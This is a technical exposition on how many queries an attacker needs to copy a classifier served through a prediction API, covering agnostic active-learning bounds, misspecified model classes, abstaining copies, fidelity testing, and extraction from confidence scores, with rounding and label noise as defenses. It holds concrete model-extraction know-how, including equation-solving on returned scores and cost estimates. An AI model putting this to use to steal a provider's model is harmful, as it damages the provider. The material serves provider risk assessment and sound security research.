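Kääriäinen proved in 2006 that for some victims, any active learner needs on the order of ν²/ε² queries. In *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning*, Price and Zhou (2023) credit Kääriäinen and Beygelzimer and colleagues (2009) with the version that includes the VC dimension d, which is d·ν²/ε². *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) explains that Kääriäinen's proof reduces active learning to estimating a mean, as in finding out which way a slightly biased coin leans.

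Suppose 10% of payments come from a new kind of account, and the models in the attacker's class can only flag all of these payments or none of them. On all other payments, the attacker already knows how to match the victim. The victim flags either 55% or 45% of the new accounts' payments, in no pattern the attacker can see. If it flags 55%, a copy that flags them all disagrees with the victim on 4.5% of all payments, and a copy that flags none disagrees on 5.5%. The better copy's error, ν, is therefore 4.5%, and the other copy has an excess error of 1%. An attacker who wants an excess error below 1% has to find out whether the victim flags 55% or 45%.

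Querying a payment from a new account is like tossing a coin that comes up heads either 55% or 45% of the time. After n tosses, the share of heads has a standard deviation of about 0.5/√n. To identify the direction of the bias correctly 95% of the time, the attacker needs the five-point bias to be at least 1.645 standard deviations, which takes about 270 tosses. If the wrong choice adds only a tenth of a point to the error rate, the coin is biased by half a point, and the attacker needs about 27,000 tosses.

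In general, the bias is of order ε/ν, so finding its direction takes order (ν/ε)² queries. With d kinds of account, each with its own coin, the total is of order d·ν²/ε².

Choosing the payments cleverly doesn't help, because they all look alike to the attacker. The victim always gives the same answer to the same payment, but that doesn't help either, as long as there are many payments and the attacker can't predict the pattern of answers. Synthesizing payments is no better, because the victim's answers to them may be unrelated to its answers to real ones.

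This lower bound applies to the victims that are hardest to steal. A real victim's exceptions may follow a pattern that a different model class could capture, and an attacker who switches to that class gets a smaller ν. The bound is also weak when ν is below ε, because ν²/ε² is then less than 1 and the lower bounds for the realizable case, which still apply, are usually larger.

### Removing the disagreement coefficient

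The upper bound of order θ·d·ν²/ε² and the lower bound of order d·ν²/ε² differ by a factor of θ. Many researchers were pessimistic about the gap. If ν is a fixed constant, Kääriäinen's lower bound is of order 1/ε², the same order as the number of labels passive learning needs. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* cites this bound to support its remark that "not much can be said in the general case".

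*Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) closed the gap in the leading term, which dominates when ε is small relative to ν. Its new algorithm achieves a leading term of order d·ν²/ε² for every class of finite VC dimension, whatever its θ. The passive leading term is d·ν/ε², so with constants set to 1, random querying takes 1/ν times as many queries, which is 20 times as many at ν = 5% and 100 times as many at ν = 1%.

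This advantage doesn't grow as the target gets stricter, unlike the exponential savings in the realizable case. At ν = 5%, the ratio of the leading terms is 20 whether the attacker wants an excess error of 0.1% or 0.001%. Either kind of attacker needs four times as many queries each time ε halves.

*Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) describes the strategy behind the 2025 result as adaptively isolating "variance regions", where models that look about equally good differ a lot. Such models are hard to rank because each query there counts against one or the other almost at random. Earlier methods spread their queries over the whole disagreement region, most of which may lie outside the variance regions.

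An example shows why these areas can't be large. Suppose models f and g each disagree with the victim on 5% of inputs but differ from each other on 8%. On every input in that 8%, exactly one of them is wrong, so one model must be wrong on at least half of them, or 4% of all inputs. That model can be wrong on at most another 1% of inputs elsewhere. Once the attacker sets the 8% aside, the class has a model whose disagreements with the victim on the remaining 92% make up at most 1% of all inputs, down from 5%.

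The attacker then looks for another pair of good models that differ a lot on the remaining inputs, and repeats the process. Each time, the lowest disagreement on the remaining inputs falls by nearly half the probability of the area set aside. This disagreement starts at ν and can't fall below zero, so the areas set aside can have a total probability of only about 2ν.

The attacker needs many queries only on this small part of the traffic. To keep the overall excess error to ε, the attacker has to measure differences there to within about ε/(2ν), which takes order d·ν²/ε² queries. On the other inputs, the models that still look good differ little from one another, so comparing them takes far fewer queries when ε is small.

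The full bound also has lower-order terms, which matter for an attacker with a modest target. If ν = 0, the leading term vanishes and the lower-order terms must cover the realizable case, where Hanneke and Yang's lower bound is of order at least min(s, 1/ε). For a class with an infinite star number s, such as linear classifiers, their sum must therefore be at least of order 1/ε. With d = 64, ν = 0.5% and ε = 1%, the leading term is 16 queries, while the lower-order terms add at least on the order of 100. So when the attacker's class nearly contains the victim, the estimates from the realizable case matter more than the factor ν.

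The table compares the bounds without confidence terms, constants, or logarithmic factors other than log(1/ε). The last column gives the ratio of each bound's ν²/ε² or ν/ε² term to that of random querying.

| Bound | Queries | What it guarantees | Share of random querying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random querying | d·ν/ε² + d/ε | enough for any victim and traffic | 1 |
| Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni | θ·d·(ν²/ε² + log(1/ε)) | enough, if θ is known | θ·ν |
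| Hanneke | d·ν²/ε² + lower-order terms | enough for any victim and traffic | ν |
| Kääriäinen; Beygelzimer and colleagues | d·ν²/ε² | some victims need this many | ν |

All of these numbers measure queries, not computing time. For a large class, an attacker may have far too little computing power to search for pairs of good models that differ a lot. The 2025 result therefore describes what an attacker with unlimited computing power could do. That is the cautious assumption for a provider, but the result doesn't show that anyone has a practical attack that uses so few queries.

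### How close an attacker can get to the optimum

The bounds in the table depend on the class only through d and θ, but two classes with the same d and θ can differ greatly in how hard they are to learn. Price and Zhou instead compare their algorithm with the best possible one for the same class and input distribution.

Let m\* be the number of queries that the best possible method needs to reach error ν + ε against every victim that some model in the class matches to within ν. Price and Zhou's theorem says that if ε is at least some constant times ν, their method needs at most order

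(m\* + log(1/δ))·log(N/δ)

queries. Here N is the covering number at radius ν, which is at most |F|, and m\* refers to values of ν and ε that differ from the attacker's by constant factors. For fixed δ, the attacker is therefore within a factor of about log|F| of the optimum.

Their method gives every model an initial weight of 1. Each wrong answer reduces a model's weight by about 18%, so an exception lowers the weight of h\* but doesn't eliminate h\*. The attacker queries inputs on which the models' weighted vote is most evenly split. The attacker picks at random among many such inputs, instead of always taking the most evenly split one, to prevent a few badly placed exceptions from spoiling the attack.

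Most of the weight may also fall on a group of very similar models that are all wrong. The vote is then lopsided almost everywhere, so the attacker has trouble finding informative queries. Price and Zhou avoid this by halving the group's share of the weight when choosing the next query.

Price and Zhou give an example in which their method beats disagreement-based methods, shown here with 1,024 models and ν = 0. Of the 1,034 inputs, each of the first 1,024 gets a 1 from a different model and a 0 from all the others. The last ten give the model's number in binary, so ten queries are enough to identify the victim. But the models disagree on all 1,034 inputs, so CAL starts by querying inputs in the order they arrive. If the inputs are equally likely, fewer than 1% of CAL's first queries go to the ten useful ones. Price and Zhou's method queries those ten first because each splits the models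 in half.

In 2021, Katz-Samuels, Zhang and colleagues proposed an algorithm that solves an experimental-design problem to determine how to distribute its queries, whereas CAL and its agnostic successors sample the disagreement region uniformly. According to Price and Zhou, the 2021 algorithm's query bound is always competitive with those based on θ and is sometimes much better, but it can still be far from the optimum.

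The factor log|F| is hard to improve. Price and Zhou prove that, for some constant c > 0, it is NP-hard to find a query strategy within a factor c·log|F| of the optimum for every class, even in the realizable case. They reduce from set cover, the problem of covering a collection of items with as few of the given sets as possible.

This NP-hardness does not by itself protect a provider. Unless P = NP, no efficient program finds a near-optimal strategy for every class, but an attacker needs a strategy for only one class and may already know a good one, such as binary search for thresholds. For thresholds, Price and Zhou's general theorem gives order log²(1/ε) queries at constant confidence, but a separate analysis of the same algorithm reduces this to order log(1/ε)·log log(1/ε).

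The theorem also assumes that the attacker knows the input distribution and can query any point in it. The running time grows polynomially with the number of models and inputs, which is too slow for rich classes. For the linear classifier with 64 features and inputs spread evenly in all directions, covering the class at radius ν = 5% takes about 2¹⁷³ models. No attacker can keep a weight for each of them. Even if one could, a guarantee of being within a factor of log N would leave a wide range of possible query counts.

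### The right value of ν for fidelity

The number of queries is very sensitive to ν, which is easy to choose wrongly because papers on agnostic active learning often call it the noise rate. Balcan and colleagues list several possible causes of a nonzero ν, including a mismatch between the class and the target, randomness and adversarial interference. If a provider always gives its true label for an input, only the mismatch contributes to ν.

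The attacker learns from the victim's answers, but Chandrasekaran and colleagues use the victim's own error for ν. That choice would make sense if the attacker learned from true labels and the victim were the best model in the class.

The mistake can distort an estimate in either direction. Suppose the victim is a linear classifier over 64 features with 10% error, and the attacker also fits linear classifiers. The correct ν is 0, because the attacker's class contains the victim. With ε = 1%, a provider who uses 10% as ν gets 6,400 queries from d·ν²/ε², whereas the margin-based formula for the realizable case gives about 290 under suitable traffic. The provider would wrongly conclude that the classifier's errors make it harder to steal.

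Suppose the victim is a neural network with 2% error, and the best linear model agrees with it on 92% of inputs. The correct ν for an attacker who fits linear models is then 8%, which gives 4,096 queries. An attacker who used 2% instead would get 256, a sixteenth as many, and stop far too early.

If the provider knows the victim's error e and the lowest error a of any model in the attacker's class, both measured on the true labels, then ν lies between a − e and a + e. It is at most a + e because the model with error a disagrees with the victim only where one of them is wrong. It is at least a − e because every model in the class has error at least a, and two models' errors can't differ by more than the fraction of inputs on which they disagree. For a network with 3% error and linear models that reach 8% at best, ν is between 5% and 11%. The leading term grows with ν², so it is almost five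 times as large at 11% as at 5%.

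## Choosing a fidelity target and a model class under misspecification

When no model in the attacker's class matches the victim, the number of queries needed to copy it depends mostly on how close the target disagreement τ is to ν, the lowest disagreement any model in the class reaches. The attacker chooses both the target and the class, so anyone estimating the number of queries has to consider which combinations require few.

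A provider can estimate ν for a given class without staging an attack. It runs the victim on a large sample of its own traffic, fits a model from the class to the answers, and measures how often the model disagrees with the victim on that sample and on fresh inputs. The rate on fresh inputs is an upper bound on ν, apart from sampling error, because the model belongs to the class. The rate on the original sample tends to be too low because fitting favours models that happen to do well on that sample. If the rates are 2.1% on fresh inputs and 1.9% on the original sample, ν is about 2%.

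### What the last fraction of a point costs

This example uses linear classifiers over 49 features with an offset, so d = 50, and assumes ν = 2%. An attacker who wants total disagreement τ can have excess error of up to ε = τ − ν. The table uses the leading term d·ν²/ε², which Hanneke proved for every class, and the passive bound d·(ν + ε)/ε², which equals d·τ/ε², with all constants set to 1.

| Target disagreement τ | Excess error ε | Active, leading term | Active, lower-order terms | Random queries |
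|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2% | 50 | 200 to 2,500 | 5,000 |
| 2.2% | 0.2% | 5,000 | 310 to 25,000 | 275,000 |
| 2.02% | 0.02% | 500,000 | 430 to 250,000 | 25 million |
| below 2% | none | no budget suffices | | no budget suffices |

The leading term implies that an active attacker needs about 5,000 extra queries to go from 96% to 97.8% fidelity, and another 495,000 to gain the next 0.18 points. At $0.0001 per query, the first step costs about 50 cents and the second about $50. A thief has little reason to pay for the second step, since a copy at 97.8% is nearly as useful as one at 97.98%. A provider should therefore estimate the cost of a target somewhat above ν, such as 1.1ν or 2ν, because the huge figures for targets just above ν are weak evidence of how safe the classifier is.

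The lower-order terms depend on the traffic. They range from d·ln(1/ε), when well-chosen queries greatly reduce the number needed, to d/ε, the number random querying would need if ν were zero. The leading term exceeds the low figure once τ is below about 2.9%, but it exceeds the high figure only when ε is below ν², which here means τ below 2.04%. For a target of 4%, the estimate therefore comes almost entirely from the realizable-case figures, and the leading term alone, 50 queries, is far too low.

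### Does it help that the victim never changes its answers?

The agnostic bounds allow for partly random labels, but assuming that the victim's answers are fixed does not, in general, remove the factor 1/ε².

*Active Learning in the Non-Realizable Case* (Kääriäinen, 2006) gives the counterexample. The attacker's class contains only two models, A and B, which differ on infinitely many inputs. Suppose these inputs make up 4% of the traffic, with no single input common enough to matter. The victim agrees with A on 51% of them and with B on 49%, in no pattern the attacker can see. Both models match the victim on all other inputs. A therefore disagrees with the victim on 1.96% of the traffic and B on 2.04%.

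Repeating an input gives the attacker no new information, but each new input on which the models differ is an independent test that favors model A 51% of the time. By the same calculation as for the new accounts in the previous section, picking the better model with 95% confidence takes about 6,800 queries. An attacker who stops as soon as one model has a decisive lead needs about 3,300 on average. A passive attacker needs about 170,000 random queries, because the models differ on only one in 25.

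The example also suggests how large the missing constants are. A class of two models has d = 1, so the leading term for this choice is (1.96/0.08)², or about 600 queries. A fixed-size test takes 6,800, about eleven times as many. Part of the gap comes from the confidence term, which matters less when d = 50, but the leading terms in the table could still be several times too low.

The argument depends on a practically endless supply of inputs on which A and B differ. If there were only 1,000, the attacker could query each one once. The answers would settle which model is better, and the attacker could also attach them to the copy as a list of exceptions. The copy would then match the victim everywhere, even though every model in the class has a disagreement of at least 1.96%.

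### The diameter of a class

The diameter K, the largest number of inputs on which two models in the class differ, measures how widely this idea applies. Two thresholds on a whole-number score from 0 to 100 differ on at most 101 inputs, so K = 101. K is infinite for thresholds on a continuous score, linear classifiers, and most other natural classes.

Ben-David and Urner (2014), in *The Sample Complexity of Agnostic Learning Under Deterministic Labels*, showed how the number of random labels needed for passive learning depends on the diameter K. If K is infinite, the number stays of order 1/ε², as with noisy answers. If K is finite, order K/ε labels are enough, up to logarithmic factors. They also give a class that can be learned with about d/ε labels if the learner may output a classifier outside the class, but that requires order d/ε² if the learner must output a member. An attacker who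 insists on a copy from the chosen class can therefore need far more labels than one who accepts a copy with exceptions attached.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* later reduced the dependence on K to its cube root. At constant confidence, the new passive bound is of order

(K^(1/3)·d^(2/3) + d)/ε,

again up to logarithmic factors, and for some classes no learner can do better. Since K is at least d, the first term is never the smaller one. The method fits the model with the fewest mistakes and then overrides it with the stored answer on every input already labelled.

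The cube root reflects a balance between finding the better model and memorizing answers. Suppose models A and B differ on 1,000 equally likely inputs that together make up 1% of the traffic, and the victim agrees with A on 60% of them. Choosing B by mistake adds 0.2 percentage points of disagreement, which is too much if ε = 0.1%. To reliably distinguish 60% agreement from 50%, the attacker needs on the order of 1/0.1² = 100 answers from these inputs, which takes about 10,000 random queries. By then the attacker has also stored the answers for nearly a tenth of the 1,000 inputs, which offsets part of the disagreement that a wrong choice would add.

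With a stronger lean, the attacker would recognize the better model sooner, and with a weaker one, fewer stored answers would make up for choosing the wrong model. The hardest lean is in between, at about K^(−1/3), where the attacker needs K^(1/3)/ε queries. For K = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, that is a lean of 10% and 10,000 queries.

The theorem gives explicit constants for two models. With K = 1,000, ε = 0.1% and 95% confidence, about 284,000 random queries are enough. An active attacker needs at most K = 1,000 queries, one for each input on which the models differ, whatever the value of ε. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* points out this contrast and leaves active learning of larger classes from deterministic labels to future work.

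### When exponential savings survive

A theorem about active learners had already settled which classes still allow exponential savings. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*, prove that a learner can have them under every input distribution, with the victim outside the class, exactly when the star number s and the diameter K are both finite. Their theorem also covers noisy answers, provided the noise stays a fixed distance away from a coin flip. For a victim with fixed answers, the number of queries is at most of order

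d·θ(ε)·log²(d/(εδ)) + K·log(K/δ).

The first term covers an ordinary disagreement-based search, and the second covers querying the inputs that the search leaves unsettled. Two particular models differ on every unsettled input, so there are at most K such inputs.

Thresholds on a continuous score show why a finite star number isn't enough. Their star number s is 2, but their diameter K is infinite, so a victim's labels on the scores between two thresholds can look like coin flips, as in Kääriäinen's example. The blocklist shows why a finite diameter isn't enough. Two models that each block one account differ on two inputs, so K = 2. But with an unlimited number of accounts, s is infinite, and finding the blocked account takes order 1/ε queries even when the victim belongs to the class.

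Suppose a class consists of a published rule with every possible set of exceptions among 20 named accounts. Its star number s and diameter K are both finite, with s = K = 20, and the attacker can query all 20 accounts. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy doubt that any nontrivial class of interest meets both conditions. If the attacker cares about only one kind of traffic, a bounded disagreement coefficient θ can replace the finite star number, but the diameter must still be finite.

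If a victim model lies well outside an attacker's model class, its provider can usually rule out a guarantee of exponential query savings for attacks that use that class. An attack on that particular victim may still need few queries, because the lower bounds concern the worst-case victim.

### Copies that may abstain

Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy also show that an attacker can avoid the factor 1/ε² without any condition on K by letting the copy abstain. A wrong answer has a loss of 1, and an abstention has a loss of 1/2 − p, slightly less than the average loss of a random guess. The attacker compares the copy's total loss with ν, the error of the best model in the class, which never abstains.

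In the example with models A and B, suppose an abstention counts as 0.49 of an error, so p = 0.01. A copy that abstains wherever A and B differ abstains on 4% of the traffic, for a loss of 1.96%. That equals the error of A, the better model, and the attacker doesn't need the 6,800 queries to identify A. If an abstention counts as 0.25 of an error, the loss is 1%, about half of A's error.

This works for any two binary classifiers. Wherever they differ, exactly one is wrong, so their average error there is 1/2. If they differ on a share w of the traffic, a copy that abstains there has a loss p·w lower than the average of their errors. The copy therefore beats both models when they differ a lot but have nearly equal errors.

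The algorithm runs a disagreement-based search in rounds. After each round, it checks how much the surviving models differ on the latest sample:

- If they differ a lot relative to the statistical uncertainty, the attacker stops. For each surviving model, the attacker considers the copy that abstains wherever that model and the best-fitting one differ, and keeps the cheapest such copy. With high probability, its total cost is below ν.
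- If they differ little, the disagreement region is small too, provided θ is moderate. The attacker goes on to the next round, which needs few queries.

The number of queries is of order

(d·θ(ε/p)/p²)·log²(d/(pεδ)),

which grows only with a power of log(1/ε) if θ is bounded. But the factor 1/p² can be large. It is 16 if an abstention costs 0.25 and 10,000 if it costs 0.49. Ignoring logarithms, this bound is lower than d·ν²/ε² only if ε is below p·ν/√θ. With ν = 2% and θ = 10, ε must be below about 0.16% at a price of 0.25 and below about 0.006% at a price of 0.49. An attacker with a modest target gains nothing from the guarantee.

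In every round, the algorithm also has to find the model with the fewest mistakes, which is intractable for many model classes. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* replaces this step with regression, which makes the approach practical.

The value of an abstaining copy depends on what the attacker wants it for. A thief who sells predictions can send the victim any input the copy abstains on, so customers get the victim's own answers where the copy would have been unreliable. If the copy abstains on 4% of a million inputs, the thief pays for 40,000 queries, or $4 at Amazon's 2019 price, instead of $100 for sending everything. But the thief depends on the provider for as long as the business runs, and the provider may still notice the theft.

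An attacker who wants to get a payment past a fraud filter may not need the difficult inputs. The attacker can avoid payments on which the copy abstains and pick one that it confidently labels as legitimate.

If the attacker needs an answer for every input, the copy can guess at random instead of abstaining. This adds p times the share of abstentions to the loss. With abstentions on 4% of inputs, that is 0.04 percentage points for p = 0.01, but a full point for p = 0.25, which could cancel the gain. So for a complete copy, the attacker needs a small p and has to accept the large factor 1/p².

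### Switching to a richer class

In the theory, the class is fixed before learning starts, but a real attacker can change it at any time. A richer class has a larger VC dimension, which raises the number of queries, but usually a smaller ν, which widens the gap between the error floor and the target error.

Suppose the attacker with 49 features adds all their squares and pairwise products, which raises d from 50 to 1,275. Suppose also that the best quadratic classifier disagrees with the victim on 0.5% of inputs, compared with 2% for the best linear one. The active figures below add d·ln(1/ε) to the leading term, with constants set to 1.

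| Target disagreement τ | Linear, active | Quadratic, active | Linear, random | Quadratic, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 250 | 4,300 | 5,000 | 42,000 |
| 2.2% | 5,300 | 5,300 | 275,000 | 97,000 |
| 2.02% | 500,000 | 5,500 | 25 million | 111,000 |
| 1% | impossible | 8,000 | impossible | 510,000 |

An active attacker who wants only a rough copy needs far fewer queries with the linear class. The two classes need the same number at 97.8% fidelity, and the quadratic class soon needs fewer above that. At 97.98% fidelity, the attacker needs 500,000 queries with the linear class because it is the wrong class for this classifier, and 5,500 with the quadratic class. The linear row alone would therefore greatly overstate how well the classifier resists theft.

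The active-learning figures for quadratic classifiers are optimistic because they depend on the assumption that well-chosen queries work as well with 1,275 features as they do for linear classifiers under favourable traffic. The products depend on the original 49 features, so the expanded inputs are far from log-concave. An attacker also cannot synthesize an arbitrary point in 1,275 dimensions, because choosing the 49 original values fixes all the others. The figures for random querying do not depend on that assumption.

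Random querying takes d·τ/(τ − ν)² queries, so at a given target τ the better class is the one with the smaller √d/(τ − ν). If one class has twice the distance τ − ν between the floor and the target, its VC dimension can be up to four times as large without requiring more queries. In the example, the larger class has 25.5 times the VC dimension, so its distance must be at least √25.5, or about 5, times as large, which happens when τ is below about 2.4%.

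The attacker doesn't know ν for each class in advance but can estimate it from random queries, reusing the same answers for any number of classes. The attacker fits each class on most of the answers and compares the fitted models on the rest. With 2,000 answers held back, a measured disagreement of 3% has a standard error of about 0.4 points, enough to tell a 3% copy from a 5% one. Answers from an active attack are less reusable because the attacker chose the inputs to separate models within one class, and another class may have its boundary in a region the attacker barely queried.

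A large ν for linear models means only that linear models are a poor choice for the attacker. A provider should therefore compute the number of queries needed with each of several model classes an attacker could plausibly try, including the victim's own, and use the lowest number.

### When the attacker knows what kind of model the victim is

The attacker may know something about the victim, such as the type of model if the provider's documentation names it, and still prefer to aim for a simpler copy. *Comparative Learning* (Hu and Peale, 2022) studies this situation for passive learning. The victim belongs to a known source class S, and the copy has to be within ε of the best model in a benchmark class B. The copy doesn't have to belong to either class.

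The relevant quantity is the mutual VC dimension m, the size of the largest set of inputs that S and B can each label in every possible way. Hu and Peale prove that, up to logarithmic and confidence terms, order m/ε² random labels are enough, and that order m/ε are necessary when m is at least 2.

The mutual VC dimension can be much smaller than the VC dimension of either class. Suppose S allows arbitrary answers on 500 accounts and always answers 1 elsewhere, while B does the same with a different list of 500 accounts. Both classes have VC dimension 500, but if the two lists share 20 accounts, then m = 20.

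If every benchmark model answers 1 on the victim's list, the attacker needs no queries. A copy that always answers 1 is right on every account outside the list and agrees with every benchmark model on the list, so no benchmark model does better. The usual method of fitting the benchmark model with the fewest mistakes also fails in this example. If the victim answers 1 everywhere, many benchmark models fit a small sample perfectly but are wrong on accounts that the sample missed.

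An attacker who needs no queries here can still end up with a bad copy. If the accounts on the victim's list make up half of the traffic and the victim answers 0 on most of them, the copy is wrong on most of that half, and so is the best benchmark model. Hu and Peale's result bounds only the copy's excess error over that model, so the attacker still has to check whether the model's own error, ν, is acceptable.

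Knowing the source class also doesn't reduce m when that class contains the benchmark class. For example, an attacker may know that the victim is a quadratic classifier and want a copy as good as the best linear one. Quadratic classifiers can label a set of points in every possible way whenever linear classifiers can, so m = 50, the same as for the linear class alone. Knowing the source class is more useful for choosing a model class, since the attacker can switch to quadratic classifiers and bring ν down to zero.

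### Fitting scores instead of labels

Most attackers fit models by minimizing a smooth loss, such as squared or logistic loss, because finding the model with the fewest mistakes is often intractable. This can add another kind of misspecification, because the model with the lowest smooth loss in the class may not be the one that agrees with the victim most often. The attacker's disagreement rate can then stay above ν even with unlimited queries.

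Earlier guarantees for active learning by regression avoid this problem by assuming that the class contains the ideal score function, the one with the lowest loss among all functions. *Active Learning via Regression Beyond Realizability* (2025) weakens this assumption for convex classes, in which the average of any two score functions is also in the class. Under its condition, the more decisively the ideal function favours a label, the more decisively the best function in the class must favour one. This condition can hold even when the ideal function lies far outside the class.

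If the victim always gives the same answer to the same input, the ideal score function is decisive everywhere. The condition then requires the best function in the class to be reasonably decisive on all real inputs too. A linear score is tied at its decision boundary, so the condition can fail when many real inputs lie near that boundary.

Earlier algorithms narrow down a single version space, and their analysis fails when the ideal function is missing from it. The 2025 algorithm instead builds the copy from several classifiers, each of which predicts only in the region where it is confident. It needs about as many labels under the weaker condition as the earlier methods did under the stronger one. A mismatch in the scores alone therefore gives a provider little protection if the labels are easy to get right.

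### Testing whether the copy is good enough

When the model class is misspecified, the attacker can't use a small disagreement region to certify the copy's fidelity, because the victim may differ from the copy even on inputs where all surviving models agree. The attacker has to test the copy against the victim on random inputs from the traffic of interest.

The simplest test is to send random inputs that the attacker did not use for training and accept the copy if it matches the victim on all of them. The calculation is the same as for checking the disagreement region, so 299 matching queries establish 99% fidelity at 95% confidence. At that confidence level, establishing a fidelity of 1 − τ takes about 3/τ queries, which is 2,995 for 99.9% fidelity and about 30,000 for 99.99%.

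Testing a close copy can take far more queries than learning it. The synthesis attack of Chen and colleagues needs at most 1,386 queries to copy a linear classifier over 64 features to 99.99% fidelity, if the traffic is uniform in all directions. An attacker who isn't sure the victim is linear would need more than 20 times as many queries to confirm the result. Learning a threshold classifier to 99.9% fidelity takes 12 queries, while testing the copy takes 2,995.

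A copy also has to be much better than the fidelity target to pass reliably. One that disagrees with the victim on 0.5% of inputs has a 22% chance of getting through 299 queries without a disagreement, and one that disagrees on 0.1% has a 74% chance. To establish 99% fidelity at 95% confidence, the attacker can instead use a longer test that allows up to one disagreement in 473 queries, or up to two in 628. The attacker must choose the length of the test in advance, because extending it after each failure would make a bad copy more likely to pass.

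Targets just above ν take the most queries to verify. Suppose the attacker wants to show that disagreement is below 2.2%, and the copy's true disagreement is 2.1%. Because these rates differ by only a tenth of a percentage point, the attacker needs about 58,000 random queries for an even chance of showing this at 95% confidence. That is more than the 5,300 to 30,000 that the active bounds give for learning a copy to that target.

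The test inputs must come from the traffic the copy is meant to handle. Agreement on synthesized inputs, or on inputs an active learner chose, is weak evidence of fidelity on other inputs. The attacker can add the test answers to the training data afterwards, but the retrained copy needs a new test to have its own guarantee.

A provider that runs a trial attack on its own classifier should not count these test queries, since a thief can use a copy without testing it.

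## Answers that carry confidence scores or deliberate errors

The estimates so far assume that the server answers each query with one correct label. Many services also return a confidence score, which gives the attacker far more information than a label does. A provider can instead reveal less by giving some wrong answers on purpose. The counting argument from the realizable case applies in both cases, because it depends only on how many bits each answer carries. Copying a linear classifier over 64 features to 99.99% fidelity takes about 675 bits if the traffic is uniform in all directions. Dividing 675 by the number of bits per answer gives the minimum number of queries.

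| What the server returns | Bits per answer, at most | Minimum queries |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence to five decimals | 16.6 | 41 |
| Confidence to two decimals | 6.7 | 102 |
| Correct label | 1 | 675 |
| Label, wrong 10% of the time at random | 0.53 | 1,270 |
| Label, wrong 40% of the time at random | 0.029 | 23,000 |
| Label, wrong 48% of the time at random | 0.0012 | 585,000 |

The last three rows use Shannon's formula for a noisy channel. A label that is wrong with probability ρ carries at most 1 + ρ·log₂ρ + (1 − ρ)·log₂(1 − ρ) bits.

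### Solving for the model from its scores

Logistic regression is a linear classifier that converts its weighted sum of the features, w·x + b, into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)). An attacker who sees p can reverse the conversion, because

ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + b.

Each answer gives a linear equation in the d weights and the offset b, so d + 1 suitably chosen queries determine all of them.

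Suppose the payment service runs a logistic regression on the risk score and returns its confidence that a payment should be flagged. A payment with risk 0 gets a confidence of 0.002025, and one with risk 1 gets 0.978119. The formula converts these to weighted sums of −6.2 and 3.8, so the sum rises by 10 between the two payments and crosses zero at the threshold, 0.62. With labels alone, binary search took 12 queries and located the threshold only approximately.

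Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, ran this attack on logistic regressions trained on public datasets. It took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, compared with an average of about 2,050 for an attack that used only labels, and the copies matched the original models on every tested input. The number of queries this attack needs doesn't depend on how closely the copy must match the original or on how much data the provider trained on. The attacker can also choose all the inputs in advance and send them as one batch.

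With more than two categories, or with a neural network, the equations are no longer linear, and the attacker solves them approximately by fitting a model to the scores. For a network with 20 hidden units and 2,225 parameters, Tramèr and colleagues reached 98.2% fidelity on test data with 1,112 queries (about half a query per parameter) and 99.96% with 11,125 (five per parameter). The fit can get stuck at a model that doesn't quite match the victim, which doesn't happen with logistic regression.

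A decision tree gives every input in the same leaf the same confidence score, so the attacker has no equations to solve but can use the score to identify the leaf. The attacker changes one feature at a time and, when the score changes, finds the exact split by binary search. On the prediction service BigML, this took 1,722 queries for a tree with 26 leaves, or 1,150 when the attacker also sent inputs with some features missing.

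### What rounding does

A provider can round the scores, and the table suggests how far it must round them. Without an offset, solving the equations for 64 features takes 64 answers. A score rounded to four decimals carries about 13 bits, so 64 answers could still hold the 675 bits needed for 99.99% fidelity. A score rounded to three decimals carries just under 10 bits, so 64 answers would fall slightly short.

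Tramèr and colleagues found a similar pattern for logistic regressions with several categories. Rounding the confidence scores to four or five decimals had no effect on the attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but it still did far better than an attack that used only labels.

How much rounding hinders the attacker depends on which payments they query. When confidences are rounded to two decimals, a payment with risk 0 gets 0.00, which the attacker can't use because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Payments with risks of 0.5 and 0.7 get 0.23 and 0.69, and solving the two equations puts the threshold at 0.6203. If risk scores are uniformly distributed, a copy built from those two queries disagrees with the victim on 0.03% of payments.

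Rounding confidence scores protects classification trees better, because an attacker can't tell apart two leaves with the same rounded score. Rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack on most of the trees that Tramèr and colleagues tested, but it didn't help two of them until the provider rounded to two decimals.

Adding random noise to the scores turns the attack into a regression problem. Chandrasekaran and colleagues explain that the excess squared error of a linear regression falls in proportion to 1/n after n queries, and that choosing the queries well improves only the constant. Noisy scores can therefore prevent the exponential reduction in queries, but each score may still give the attacker more information than a label would.

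### Random errors in the labels

A server might instead return only labels and sometimes flip them. The standard assumption, called bounded noise or Massart noise, is that the probability of a wrong answer is at most some fixed ρ below 1/2 for every input. We also assume that the server decides afresh whether to flip the label each time it answers a query. Fidelity here means agreement with f\*, the model that produces the labels before any are flipped.

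An attacker can then repeat each query and take the majority answer. Chandrasekaran and colleagues work out the price. Take any query-synthesis learner that needs q correct labels and fails with probability at most δ. If the attacker repeats each query r times, the majority is wrong with probability at most e^(−r(1 − 2ρ)²/8). There are q queries, so the chance that any majority is wrong is at most q times that. Setting this equal to δ gives

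r = 8·ln(q/δ)/(1 − 2ρ)²,

and the whole attack takes q·r queries and succeeds with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

For ρ = 0.4, r is 200 times the logarithm. With q = 900 and δ = 5%, the attacker repeats each query about 1,960 times, for a total of 1.76 million queries. At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per query, the attack costs $176, so even this crude method is affordable. Hoeffding's inequality, which is sharper, replaces the 8 with a 2 and cuts the cost to $44.

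Under bounded noise the correct label is always the more likely one, so the number of queries needed to copy a linear classifier still grows only with log(1/ε). The agnostic bound is much too high here. When answers are wrong 40% of the time, a copy that disagrees with f\* on 1% of inputs has an excess error of only 0.2%. Putting ν = 40% and ε = 0.2% into d·ν²/ε² gives 2.56 million queries for 99% fidelity, and a hundred times as many for 99.9%.

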